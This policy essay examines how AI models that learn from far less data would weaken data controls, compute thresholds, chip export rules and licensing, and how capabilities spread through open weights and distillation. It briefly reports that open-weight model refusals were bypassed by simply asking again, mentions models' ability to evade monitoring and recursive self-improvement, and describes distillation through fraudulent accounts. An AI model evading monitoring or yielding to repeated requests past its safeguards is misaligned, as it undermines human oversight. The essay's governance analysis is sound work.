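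If models needed far less data, institutions that hold dangerous data would have to prevent much smaller thefts. Suppose a laboratory holds 100,000 measurements and a useful model needs 50,000 of them. A thief has to copy half the dataset, which download limits and monitoring software should catch. After a hundredfold gain in sample efficiency, the thief would need only 500 measurements, and an approved scientist might download that many in an ordinary week. Trusted research environments would then be much safer than download limits, because the raw data never leaves them. A rival laboratory could also produce 500 measurements far more cheaply than 50,000, so secrecy at one institution would protect less unless governments also controlled who could do the experiments.

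Restricted data can also leak through models trained on it. A company with permission to use the data could sell access to the resulting model, and a customer could train another model on its answers. Thakur and Hausenloy warn in *Opportunities and Challenges of Frontier Data Governance with Synthetic Data* that machine-generated data could undermine data controls in general. A more efficient learner would need fewer answers, so the company would be less likely to notice. This is a strong argument for keeping such models inside the secure environment or checking who uses them, as NTI proposes.

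How dangerous a dataset is also depends on the model that learns from it. *Data-Centric AI Governance* calls for methods that assess data and models together, and any system of security levels would need something similar. A dataset that is too small to train a dangerous model in 2026 might be large enough for a more sample-efficient model in 2030, and by then it could have been public for four years. Officials could classify new data according to what future models might learn from it, but they would then have to restrict more than 1 per cent of biological data. These restrictions would burden scientists before anyone knew whether such models would exist.

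## Compute thresholds, chip controls and developer licences

The EU and several US states decide which AI models to regulate partly by how much computation went into training them, and the US government restricts who can buy the chips needed for training. These controls don't act on data, but a model that reads less text usually takes less computation to train. A large gain in sample efficiency could therefore bring capable models below the thresholds and let developers train them on a few hundred chips, unless the new learning method needed as much extra computation as it saved by using less text. Developer licences have a similar weakness, because the state must first find out who needs one.

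### How training compute depends on data

Developers and regulators usually estimate training compute, C, from the number of active parameters, N, and the number of tokens the model processes, D, including repeats:

C ≈ 6ND

Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more. N counts only active parameters because many large models use only some of their parameters for each token.

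A model with 200 billion active parameters that reads 30 trillion tokens once takes:

6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations

If a better method needed only a thousandth of the text, training the same model with one pass through those 30 billion tokens would take 3.6 × 10²² operations. If the method needed 1,000 passes, the total would return to 3.6 × 10²⁵.

Suppose that sample efficiency rises by a factor a, and that each distinct token takes k times as much computation as before because the developer makes more passes, uses a larger model or trains an ensemble. Then:

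C_new = C_old · k / a

| Text and method | a | k | Training compute (FLOP) | Above 10²⁵ (EU) | Above 10²⁶ (California) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 trillion tokens, one pass | 1 | 1 | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| 30 billion tokens, one pass | 1,000 | 1 | 3.6 × 10²² | No | No |
| 30 billion tokens, 100 passes | 1,000 | 100 | 3.6 × 10²⁴ | No | No |
| 30 billion tokens, 1,000 passes | 1,000 | 1,000 | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
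| 30 billion tokens, 1,000 passes, five models | 1,000 | 5,000 | 1.8 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes |

The last row assumes that a regulator adds up the compute for all five models. A developer that distilled them into a single model might argue that only the final training run counts.

The effect on oversight therefore depends on k as well as a. In experiments on data-efficient training so far, k has been very large. Mandal's ensemble, trained on only 100 million tokens, matched ordinary models trained on 1.29 billion, but it took about 2,000 times as much computation as one compute-optimal pass over the larger collection. A developer who saved text in this way would be easier for a compute regulator to notice. A few methods save both text and computation. In a 2026 experiment by Lee and colleagues, a short period of training on patterns from simple programs made later training on text about 1.5 times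 faster. This would help a developer but is too small a saving to change which actors can train a leading model.

Post-training also limits how far the total can fall, because reinforcement learning uses computation to generate the model's practice attempts. If a developer used 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations for pretraining and the same number for post-training, a thousandfold cut in pretraining would only halve the total, leaving it above the EU threshold. The total would fall much further only if models also learned from fewer attempts.

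The benefit of a learning method may also grow with the size of the training run. Tom Davidson's *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a technique makes a run of 10²⁰ operations only 1.1 times more efficient, but a run of 10²⁵ operations four times more efficient. If a human-like learning method behaved this way, it would help developers with the most chips first, and compute thresholds would remain useful for longer.

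### A childhood as a training run

The brain offers a different way to estimate how much computation learning requires. In a 2020 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith estimated how many operations per second a computer would need to match a human brain. His central figure was 10¹⁵, and his range ran from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. Eighteen years is about 570 million seconds, so at the central figure a childhood takes:

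10¹⁵ × (5.7 × 10⁸) ≈ 6 × 10²³ operations

Estimates of the computation in a human childhood range from 6 × 10²¹ to 6 × 10²⁵ operations. The central estimate is a seventeenth of the EU threshold, and even the highest is below California's. A data-centre chip such as Nvidia's H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak. If 1,000 of these chips could share the learning and ran at 40 per cent of their peak speed, they would perform a childhood's worth of computation in about 16 days, using the central estimate.

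Carlsmith assumed that the computer already had the right software, which nobody has written. A brain also learns from one experience after another, so developers might not be able to divide the same kind of learning among many chips. Even so, his estimate is a good reason to doubt that sample-efficient learning always requires enormous amounts of computation. The estimate leaves out the computation needed to find the method. A developer that needed a hundred full-length attempts would use about 6 × 10²⁵ operations in all, although each attempt would be well below the EU threshold.

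Byrnes expects brain-like learning to need still less computing power. He guesses that one gaming graphics card would be about enough for an AI with human-level ability and speed, even to train it from scratch. Such a card performs roughly 10¹⁴ operations a second, so 18 years of learning would take about 6 × 10²² operations, which is within Carlsmith's range. A thousand cards sharing the work could finish in about a week. If Byrnes is right, a compute threshold could not separate dangerous training runs from the ordinary work of a university department, and chip controls would have to cover gaming computers. He bases his guess mainly on how much computation he thinks the brain does, and only partly on how little data people need.

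Critics reply that the known ways of learning from less experience generally use more computation. These include practising in the system's own simulation of the world, replaying old experiences and planning many moves ahead. One critic thinks that training such an AI would take at least 1,000 times the computing power of the best gaming card. Another doubts that a card could hold enough parameters, and thinks training on it might take years or decades. A gaming card has room for far fewer parameters than the brain has synapses. Byrnes rejects this comparison because he thinks the brain works very differently from a giant language model.

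The experiments with current methods support the critics but are weak evidence about a different kind of learner. The critics also accept that a gaming card might be able to run the finished model, so their argument supports controls on training more than controls on use.

### The thresholds now in force

Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model counts as posing systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations (Kumar and Manning, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, 2025). The developer must then assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. California's SB 53 uses 10²⁶ operations, and its strictest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish their safety protocols and report critical incidents to the state (Maginative, *Gov. Newsom Signs SB 53, Establishing AI Safety Reporting Requirements*). New York's RAISE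 Act originally combined the 10²⁶ threshold with a test of how much the developer had spent on computation. Amendments agreed with the governor when she signed it in December 2025 replaced the spending test with California's revenue test. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists Illinois as the third state with a law of this kind.

The example run of 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations is 3.6 times the EU threshold, so a fourfold net saving in computation would put it below. Matching an adult's data efficiency would require a gain by a factor of thousands. Ordinary progress can therefore undermine a threshold long before anyone builds a human-like learner. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a rate of two- to sixfold a year for improvements in algorithmic efficiency. At that rate, the computation needed for a fixed level of performance falls tenfold in 1.3 to 3.3 years.

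California's threshold already misses some leading models. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed in December 2026 that most of the company's Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. He also said that outsiders generally overestimate the company's training compute, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. Anthropic had earlier told the programmer Simon Willison (2025) that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶-operation model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars, though it expected future models to be much bigger.

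McCandlish concluded from this that a compute threshold of 10²⁶ alone could miss capable models, 凤凰网 reports. He said it had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, outside the rules. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ for large developers. McCandlish believes Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors, so the lower threshold might bring more Anthropic models under regulation than models from most other companies.

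The disclosure also worried people who want an international agreement to slow AI development. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, discusses Plan A, a proposal for developers to publish their algorithms while governments monitor every cluster large enough to use them. If smaller clusters can train dangerous models, publishing the algorithms could help unmonitored developers. In reply, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that Anthropic had spoken of most, not all, of its models, so the strongest could still have taken more than 10²⁶ operations. He roughly estimated that one of them took 3 × 10²⁶, and that newer methods might reduce that threefold to 10²⁶. His reply shows that the disclosure doesn't by itself defeat compute monitoring. But another threefold improvement would put such a model well below 10²⁶ operations.

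Until recently, analysts worried more that thresholds would cover too many models than that they would miss capable ones. Kumar and Manning forecast in April 2025 that 103 to 306 models would exceed the EU threshold by the end of 2028. Epoch AI concluded that regulators would have to raise such thresholds over time or cope with many qualifying models. Both problems can occur together, because cheaper chips allow unremarkable models to cross a fixed threshold while better algorithms allow some of the most capable models to stay below it.

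Lowering the threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ operations would make up for 1.3 to 3.3 years of algorithmic progress at the rates above. But if data needs fell a thousandfold and developers trained on the data only once, the threshold would have to be below 3.6 × 10²². No single threshold could then pick out the dangerous runs, because one that low would also cover the first Comma model, which took about 4.2 × 10²² operations to train on openly licensed text and is far weaker than today's leading models.

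*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends using thresholds only to identify models that might be risky, whose developers would then have to notify a regulator and test them. Safeguards would depend on the test results. Used this way, a threshold that covers too many models does less harm, because a harmless model only has to go through some tests. But a more efficient training method would cause the opposite mistake, in which a risky model falls below the threshold and is never tested.

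The EU can respond to such mistakes more easily than California. The European Commission can change its threshold without a new law, and it can classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk because of its capabilities or reach. California's legislators removed the attorney general's power to adjust SB 53's definitions, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Instead, the state's Department of Technology must recommend updates every year (Governor of California, 2025). If the computation needed for training fell suddenly, the threshold could become obsolete before legislators acted on a recommendation.

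### What chip controls would still limit

The US requires licences to export advanced AI chips to China, and has gradually extended this rule to companies that could get around it by using chips elsewhere. Guidance from May 2026 confirmed that exporters need a licence to supply any company whose ultimate parent is based in China, even if the company itself is in another country, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. Under a rule published in the Federal Register in January 2026, licence applicants must list customers who would use the chips over the internet if those customers, or their parent companies, are in China or seven other countries or territories. The data centre must also screen its customers to prevent unauthorised access.

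A further rule took effect on 19 November 2026. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Until then, Chinese laboratories could use Nvidia chips in overseas data centres without importing any. *The Business Times* reported, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot, a leading Chinese developer, expected the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost this access completely. If that is right, chips are now a serious constraint on Chinese developers.

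Such controls work because the chips needed to train a leading model are hard to hide. The example run of 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations would keep 10,000 H100 chips busy for 104 days at 40 per cent of their peak speed. At the same speed, a run of 3.6 × 10²² operations would take 100 chips about ten days. A data centre could supply that much computing power without it counting as "significant", and a smuggler could carry the chips in about 13 ordinary servers. To stop a run of that size, officials would have to watch thousands of small customers.

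They would also have to deal with chips already in place. The May guidance does not require genuine data centre operators to stop using their existing chips, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg (2026). Epoch AI estimated that the best-resourced developers, including the AI laboratories within Google and Meta, probably still had less than half of the world's AI computing power. If a capable model took only 100 chips to train, many of the other owners could train one without buying more chips.

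Chip controls would still limit how widely a country could use its models. Running a model takes about two operations per active parameter for each token it produces, or 4 × 10¹¹ operations per token for the example model. That model's original training run takes as much computation as producing 900 tokens a day for each of 100 million people over 1,000 days. If training compute fell a thousandfold, training would take as much computation as serving those people for one day. A country with few chips could then train a capable model but might not be able to offer it to its whole population, or run enough copies to automate much of its research.

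That remaining limit would do little to stop a small group that wanted one copy for a harmful purpose. It would matter much more in a contest between states, where the number of AI workers each side could run might be as important as the quality of its best model. Chip controls would also remain more effective if the new method used extra computation to learn from less text. The country with more chips would then gain most from the method, even if everyone knew how it worked.

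### Counting all of a company's computation

A regulator can track all of a company's chip use, not just single training runs. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that each AI company log every job, including how many chip-hours it used, who ran it and what it was for. Auditors would check the records, and the company would publish how it divides its computation among research on new capabilities, service to customers and other work. In one of their examples, a company slows development by cutting capabilities research from 66 to 20 per cent of its computation.

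This approach would detect the search for a data-efficient method even if every experiment was small. It could also slow that search. Karthik Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which software progress is proportional to:

(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

By this formula, cutting research compute from 66 per cent of a fixed total to 20 per cent would slow progress to about 58 per cent of its previous speed. Research would go on, because people and AI systems would still have ideas and could test the best ones first. Tadepalli argues that the growth of research compute explains much of the recent acceleration at Anthropic, and that this favours rules restricting such compute. The exponents come from a simple model, so the 58 per cent figure is only an illustration.

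Company-wide accounts are less useful once someone has found the method. Dean and Larsen admit that their basic procedure would not be reliable enough if a company tried to cheat, but they think additional audits could limit the error to about 6 per cent. In a company with 100,000 chips, that is 6,000 chips. At the speed assumed above, 6,000 chips would take about 174 days to complete the original example run, but only about four hours to complete the run that used a thousandth of the computation.

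Some of the necessary information is becoming available. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how the company allocates its compute, how much of its AI research is done by AI systems and how well it can oversee its AI agents. The company also plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal systems. Anthropic published the figures voluntarily, however, and they can't show what a secretive competitor is doing.

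In December 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and State Senator Josh Becker introduced a bill to cap the share of computing power that large laboratories can devote to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop more powerful successors. The bill would apply to the five fastest-moving laboratories. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that state officials would adjust the caps every quarter and that independent reviewers would verify monthly safety reports. A cap on a share of computing power doesn't become obsolete as training comes to need less compute, but it doesn't limit the total, so a company that doubled its chips could double the computing power it devotes to self-improvement and stay within the cap.

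### How a developer licence would work

A licensing system would require a developer to get permission before training or releasing certain models. The rules would have to define who needs a licence, for instance anyone planning a training run above a compute threshold. The developer's application would describe the model, its training data, the developer's computer security and its testing plans. Inspectors could check these claims before and during the run, and again before release. A developer that broke the conditions could be fined, lose its licence or have to shut the model down.

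Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a US Senate subcommittee in May 2023 that a new agency should license AI work above a certain level of capability and be able to revoke licences. Microsoft also supported licences that year for highly capable models and the data centres that run them. In September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed an independent body that would license developers of sophisticated general-purpose models. Developers would have to test models before release, manage their data and risks, and report harmful incidents.

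Opponents argued that licences would protect large companies from competition and make open-weight models very difficult to release. IBM's representative at the May hearing wanted the government to regulate particular uses of AI instead. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, argued that licensing was neither feasible nor effective, because falling costs would let others train capable models without permission. Legislators have often avoided calling their proposals licensing. A California State Assembly analysis of SB 1047, a safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, included an assurance that the bill "does not create a state-sponsored licensing regime for AI".

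Kapoor and Narayanan's objection would become much stronger if a capable model took 30 billion tokens and 100 chips to train. Finding out who needs a licence is the step that depends most on inputs a regulator can see. Today a regulator can require chip sellers and cloud companies to report any customer who buys or rents 10,000 chips. A developer using 100 chips would look like any of thousands of legitimate customers, and it would no longer buy enough text to attract notice.

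The later steps would weaken less for a developer that the state already knew. A licence application could list every book in a training set of 2,250 books, and inspectors could read them. Inspectors could also test the model without knowing how much text or computation had gone into it. However, they would have to act faster. They could test the model every two weeks during a 104-day training run and stop the run if the model developed a dangerous ability, but a ten-day run would end before the first test.

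A penalty works only if the state can find the developer and the developer has something to lose. According to the think tank Brookings, SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 per cent of revenue for a company with revenue of $500 million. Losing a licence would cost a large company far more but would barely affect an anonymous group. Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, penalising its developer cannot remove their copies.

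California took a step towards licence-like controls in November 2026. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced recommendations for mandatory state safety standards for all AI companies, independent testing during training and deployment, and a state power to order an immediate shutdown. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) explains that SB 53 currently relies on companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, which public bodies can then check. AEI defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. That is a reasonable argument against writing technical methods into law, but a weaker one against inspections, because a company's own disclosures are least reliable when its interests conflict with the public's.

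### Triggers that depend on capability

A government could base its rules on what a model can do, so that a developer wouldn't escape them by using less text or fewer chips. Pretraining loss is one possible measure. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November 2026 that laboratories adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and promise not to pass each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Because loss measures the result of pretraining, a limit would apply at the same level of performance however much text or computing power a developer used.

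In Anthropic's reply, Kaplan agrees that loss is useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but argues that it is a poor limit on its own. *Anthropic の研究* (2026), oaoage's Japanese summary of his article, gives figures that support this. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its reasoning model o3 (0.876 against 0.902) but also a lower score on a capability index (137 against 149). Three versions of Claude Sonnet with nearly the same loss scored 130, 133 and 140. Reinforcement learning, which pretraining loss does not reflect, can explain much of these differences.

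Laboratories also measure loss with their own code, so their numbers are not directly comparable. A regulator could fix this by testing every model on the same secret text. It would be harder to prevent developers from shifting their effort to reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks could be more dangerous. He favours combining measures of overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring and the extent to which AI speeds up AI research.

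Direct tests of dangerous abilities would come closer to measuring what regulators care about. But regulators can't test a model before it exists, so they can't use test results to decide who needs permission to begin training. They could ask developers to forecast a model's abilities from smaller versions, but a new learning method might improve with experience in ways those versions don't show. Tests can also miss abilities that appear only after further training or with better prompts. Above all, a developer who hides from the state won't submit a model for testing. Capability tests are therefore a good way to decide how strictly to treat a known developer, but regulators need another way to find developers.

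### Triggers that depend on size or spending

Company size is easier to observe. Revenue appears in accounts that companies already keep, and it doesn't depend on how they train their models. But SB 53 applies its revenue test only to developers that also meet its compute threshold, so a large company that trained its model very efficiently could still fall outside the rules. Removing the compute test for companies with more than $500 million in revenue would close that gap, but it would also cover many businesses with no advanced AI unless the law applied only to developers of general-purpose models.

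A revenue test would not cover well-funded start-ups that have no product, such as Flapping Airplanes. If that company succeeded in making models data-efficient, it could build an important model before it had substantial revenue. Total spending on AI research would be a better test for such a company, because it has to pay researchers and buy computation long before it sells anything.

Spending on a single run is a much weaker test. SB 1047 would have covered some fine-tuned models if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, according to the text in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*. The bill adjusted such amounts for inflation, but the cost of training a model to a given capability falls far faster than prices rise. CNAS, a US think tank, estimated a fall of about a thousandfold in five years from better algorithms and cheaper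 hardware combined. At that rate, a $100 million run would cost $10 million after 20 months.

A sharp fall in data needs could produce the whole five-year change at once. At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, the example run costs about $50 million, and a version that needs a thousandth of the computation costs about $50,000. Any sensible spending limit that covered the second run would also cover a great deal of student research. Discovering the method would probably still be expensive, so a test based on a company's total research spending could identify the first developer to use it, but not someone who copied it afterwards.

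The California bill aimed at the five fastest-moving laboratories selects them by rank instead of a fixed threshold. The state would not have to keep changing a number as training became cheaper, but it would need a fair way to measure which laboratories were moving fastest. Rank is a reasonable basis for limiting a race among leaders, but it is a poor way to keep everyone from obtaining a particular ability, because a sixth laboratory could have equally dangerous models and remain outside the rules.

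### Triggers that depend on release

A model's release is the easiest event for a regulator to notice, because a company has to tell customers what it is selling. A rule could require tests before any developer offers a general-purpose model to the public, however the developer trained it. Data efficiency would hardly affect such a rule. Cloud companies and app stores could help enforce it by refusing to distribute models that had not passed.

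The rule would work best for models that stay on a developer's own computers, because the regulator could order the company to restrict the model or switch it off if a problem appeared after release. The regulator would have to check open-weight models before publication, and a foreign or anonymous developer could upload the weights without permission. The authorities could then pursue companies that offered the model commercially, but not everyone who had a copy.

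A release rule would also not cover a company that used its model only internally. An unreleased system could still help its developer design a successor or carry out cyberattacks. This is one reason the California recommendations cover training and development as well as deployment. Federal proposals are also moving beyond public products. According to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), an updated version of the FRONTIER Act, which Representative Lori Trahan released in November, added a category of catastrophic risk from recursive self-improvement. To oversee a developer that never releases anything, a regulator would still need inspectors inside the company or a way to monitor its chips.

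## Whether capable models would spread faster

If a new training method let models learn from far less data, more companies, universities and individuals could train one that reached any given level of performance. The leading companies might still keep their lead, because the method would improve their models too and they have more customers to sell to. How quickly capable models spread would depend largely on who knew the method. Rivals now catch up within months, partly by training on the leading models' answers, but they might not be able to work out the new method from those answers.

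### What large firms would gain

Tucker and colleagues examined the intuition that better data efficiency would erode the advantage of firms with a lot of data, and concluded that it is only partly right. Through the access effect, better data efficiency lets a small company offer a product that used to require a large dataset. It also helps small teams inside large organisations, such as a group in a government agency that needs a working prototype before its colleagues will support the project.

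But large firms also get better models, and they can earn more from each improvement. Suppose a better algorithm makes people use a service 5 per cent more. That is like gaining 50 million users for a service with a billion, but only 50,000 for a service with a million. Tucker and colleagues use the term "complements" for the things that make an improvement valuable, such as products, customers and access to markets. Firms with a lot of data usually have more of them.

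In some markets nearly all customers choose the best product, even if it is only slightly better. A gain in data efficiency doesn't change which firm has the best product if every firm has the same algorithm and keeps its existing data. In other markets a product is worthless until it is good enough. Few people would buy a self-driving car that crashed every week, so a gain that made only one company's cars safe enough would give it a temporary monopoly. Followers do best where performance has a ceiling, because the leader eventually has little left to improve.

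Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, apply the same model to spending on training compute. Training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 but $5 in 2021, because chips became cheaper and algorithms improved. In their example, falling costs let a large investor, then a medium-sized company, then an individual afford a model with a given ability, but by the time the individual has it, the large investor has something better. Large investors have also raised their spending faster than others, which widens their lead.

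Pilz and colleagues expect most dangerous abilities to appear first at the largest developers, which gives governments some time before those abilities spread. They make an exception for specialised models. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took only about 10²⁰ operations to train, a thousandth as many as OpenAI's GPT-3, so a dangerous biological model might not need a large investor.

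### How the predictions have held up

Large investors have kept their lead. According to Epoch AI, every frontier model since 2023 came from the United States, and Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of 4 to 14. This counts against the investor Kai-Fu Lee's 2018 prediction, quoted by Tucker and colleagues, that once countries had enough computing power and talent, the quantity of data would be decisive, to China's advantage. Computing power has remained scarce. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on it in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

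Access has also widened. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the leading models from at most a year earlier.

The evidence on competition is mixed. On OpenRouter, a marketplace where programmers can choose among hundreds of models, open-weight models from five Chinese companies held the top five places by use in July 2026, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Most corporate work does not need the smartest model, so the leading developer does not get all the routine work. But OpenRouter is a poor guide to the whole market, because most people who use Claude reach it in other ways. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026), Cloutier, Kan and colleagues estimate that Anthropic has added more than $65 billion in annual revenue since it released Claude Code in May 2025. The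 Chinese model Kimi K3 may score higher on their tests, but they still prefer Claude Fable 5 for their own work. One reason is that Anthropic has built better products around its model, which is the advantage from complements that Tucker and colleagues described.

### How far behind open-weight models are

Between January and May 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, for example, scored 151.6 in April 2026, a level that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed five months earlier. In October 2025, Epoch AI had estimated the average lag at about three months.

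The lag depends on the skill and the test. Epoch AI found lags of 6 to 7 months in cyber skills in October 2026 and about 7 months in reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers can train on tasks that resemble a public test, so the lag on private tests is probably closer to what a user would notice.

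Cloutier and colleagues think open models are catching up faster. They found that open models took 8.5 months to match the first closed reasoning model, and 4.8 to 6 months to match the first closed agents. This is compatible with Epoch AI's steadier figures, because leading developers had released better models by the time open models matched the first ones.

Followers also use less computation for training. Epoch AI puts Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 at 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the EU's compute threshold, and makes a speculative estimate of 6.6 × 10²⁵ for OpenAI's GPT-5. Six months after GPT-5, Kimi K2.5 scored almost as high (148, against 150 for GPT-5) with about an eleventh of the computation.

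People who can download a capable open-weight model do not need training data, so human-level sample efficiency in pretraining would change little for anyone content with a general model a few months behind the best. It would matter more to someone who wanted an ability that open-weight models lack, such as fluency in a rare language or knowledge that developers had filtered out of the training data.

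### Whether defenders could keep up

If more people had more capable models, more of them could do harm, but the same models would help defenders. Tucker and colleagues use faked video as an example of the danger. A system that needed thousands of hours of footage could imitate only a few celebrities, but by 2019 researchers could imitate a person from 32 frames. The overall effect of better data efficiency would depend on whether attack or defence is easier in a particular field, how quickly people adopt defences, and which side improves more as models get better.

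In cybersecurity, the time to prepare defences can be short. In July 2026, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that leading open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind closed ones, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. AISI treats this lag as time for defenders to prepare using the best closed models, before attackers have unrestricted copies of something similar. The open models' safeguards barely hindered AISI's tests. When DeepSeek's model refused a task, the testers usually only had to ask again.

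A lead in capability helps only if people install the security fixes it produces. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, had used published security fixes for the Firefox browser to build working attacks before users received the update. Each attack cost about $1,000. But open models still can't do everything closed ones can. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged the earlier GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed US models.

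Better sample efficiency could especially help defenders, because they often have few examples of a new attack. A more efficient learner might recognise a new kind of fraud after a handful of cases. In biology, attackers might have the advantage. Pilz and colleagues warn that even a very good protein model may not find a cure for a toxin that someone designed with a weaker model.

Accidents might also become more common. Tucker and colleagues point out that large datasets tend to contain rare situations that small ones miss. A hospital that got excellent results from 500 records might deploy a system before discovering how it handled unusual patients. On the other hand, human feedback is expensive, so a model that learned more from each correction would be easier to supervise.

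### Copying a model through its answers

Rivals can obtain some of a closed model's abilities by distilling it. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese documents and found one project in which researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1. They used these answers and translations of them, 10,750 examples in all, to further train an Alibaba model. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), which carries the Reuters report, says that distillation in China has moved from academic experiments into mainstream industrial use.

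The copying that American companies object to is on a much larger scale. In February 2026 Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to the law and policy site Just Security. In September three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), accused those companies and Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens, hiding their activity behind intermediaries and saving money by sharing subscriptions. In their joint advisory, the agencies call distillation the core of the companies' development strategy.

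China rejected the accusations the next day, the Associated Press (2026) reported. Its commerce ministry had already denied that Chinese companies distilled US models and argued that the technique was widespread in both countries, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. At talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no firm commitment. A Chinese compliance specialist told Caixin Global (*AI distillation in China leaves US tech giants at odds*, 2026) that American companies had chosen lobbying over lawsuits because neither country's law clearly defines distillation.

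The two sides also disagree about how much distillation has helped. One US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The advisory is fairly strong evidence that large-scale copying took place, but it does not measure how good the Chinese models would have been without it. Brookings' *Why Washington fears China's open source AI* argues that distillation alone cannot explain how close Kimi K3 came to the best US models.

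Epoch AI's analysis supports the more modest view. Developers can distil DeepSeek's R1 with around 4 billion tokens, 1/7,500 of the 30 trillion that might be used to pretrain a leading model. But the student model must already be capable after pretraining, and smaller students learn less. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, R1 scored 71.5 per cent, while a student with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1 per cent and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8 per cent. Epoch AI guesses that distillation can shrink a tenfold gap in computing power by a factor of several but not close it. Developers would still need to do their own reinforcement learning to build broad reasoning skills.

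Distillation might also become harder. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that the abilities of distilled models might not last as companies got better at detecting distillation, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). A leading company could also sell its best model only to selected customers.

### Whether fast imitation shows that data drives progress

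In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel infers from the four-month lag that data must be the main cause of progress. He argues that rivals can copy data through a model's public interface, but can't copy hyperparameters, training tricks or small changes in architecture that way. If those caused most of the progress, rivals would find it harder to catch up.

A model's answers reflect everything that made it good, including its learning algorithm, so a rival who trains on its well-reasoned solutions benefits from that algorithm without knowing what it was. Rivals also reproduce the methods themselves. After OpenAI released o1, which used reinforcement learning to improve its reasoning, several laboratories built reasoning models within months, some with several times less computation.

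Patel's argument is stronger for smaller tricks. If developers could easily copy them all, their compute efficiency would vary less than it does. Followers seem able to stay within months of the leaders without knowing every trick, but that evidence comes from methods that differ only moderately from those everyone already uses.

The ability to learn as efficiently as a person might be harder to copy than the knowledge a model gains with it. Suppose one company's model could master an unfamiliar accounting system from its manual and a week of practice. A rival could copy the model's answers about that system, but it might need thousands of them, and it would have to start again for the next system. The answers would not reveal how the model learned the system. If the fast learning took place within the prompt, a rival might copy some of the ability by training on records of the model at work.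 Those records would probably be much less useful if the learning depended on a new way of adjusting parameters.

Rivals who did obtain the method could copy models far more easily than they can now. With a thousandfold gain in sample efficiency, they would need 16,000 exchanges instead of 16 million. That is fewer than one for each of the 24,000 accounts that Anthropic identified, so companies that look for unusually heavy use would have little to detect.

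### How long a method can stay secret

Companies have become more secretive about their methods. Pilz and colleagues note that OpenAI described GPT-2's architecture, data and algorithms in 2019 but said almost nothing about GPT-4's in 2023. Unpublished advances spread through leaks, independent discovery and employees who change jobs.

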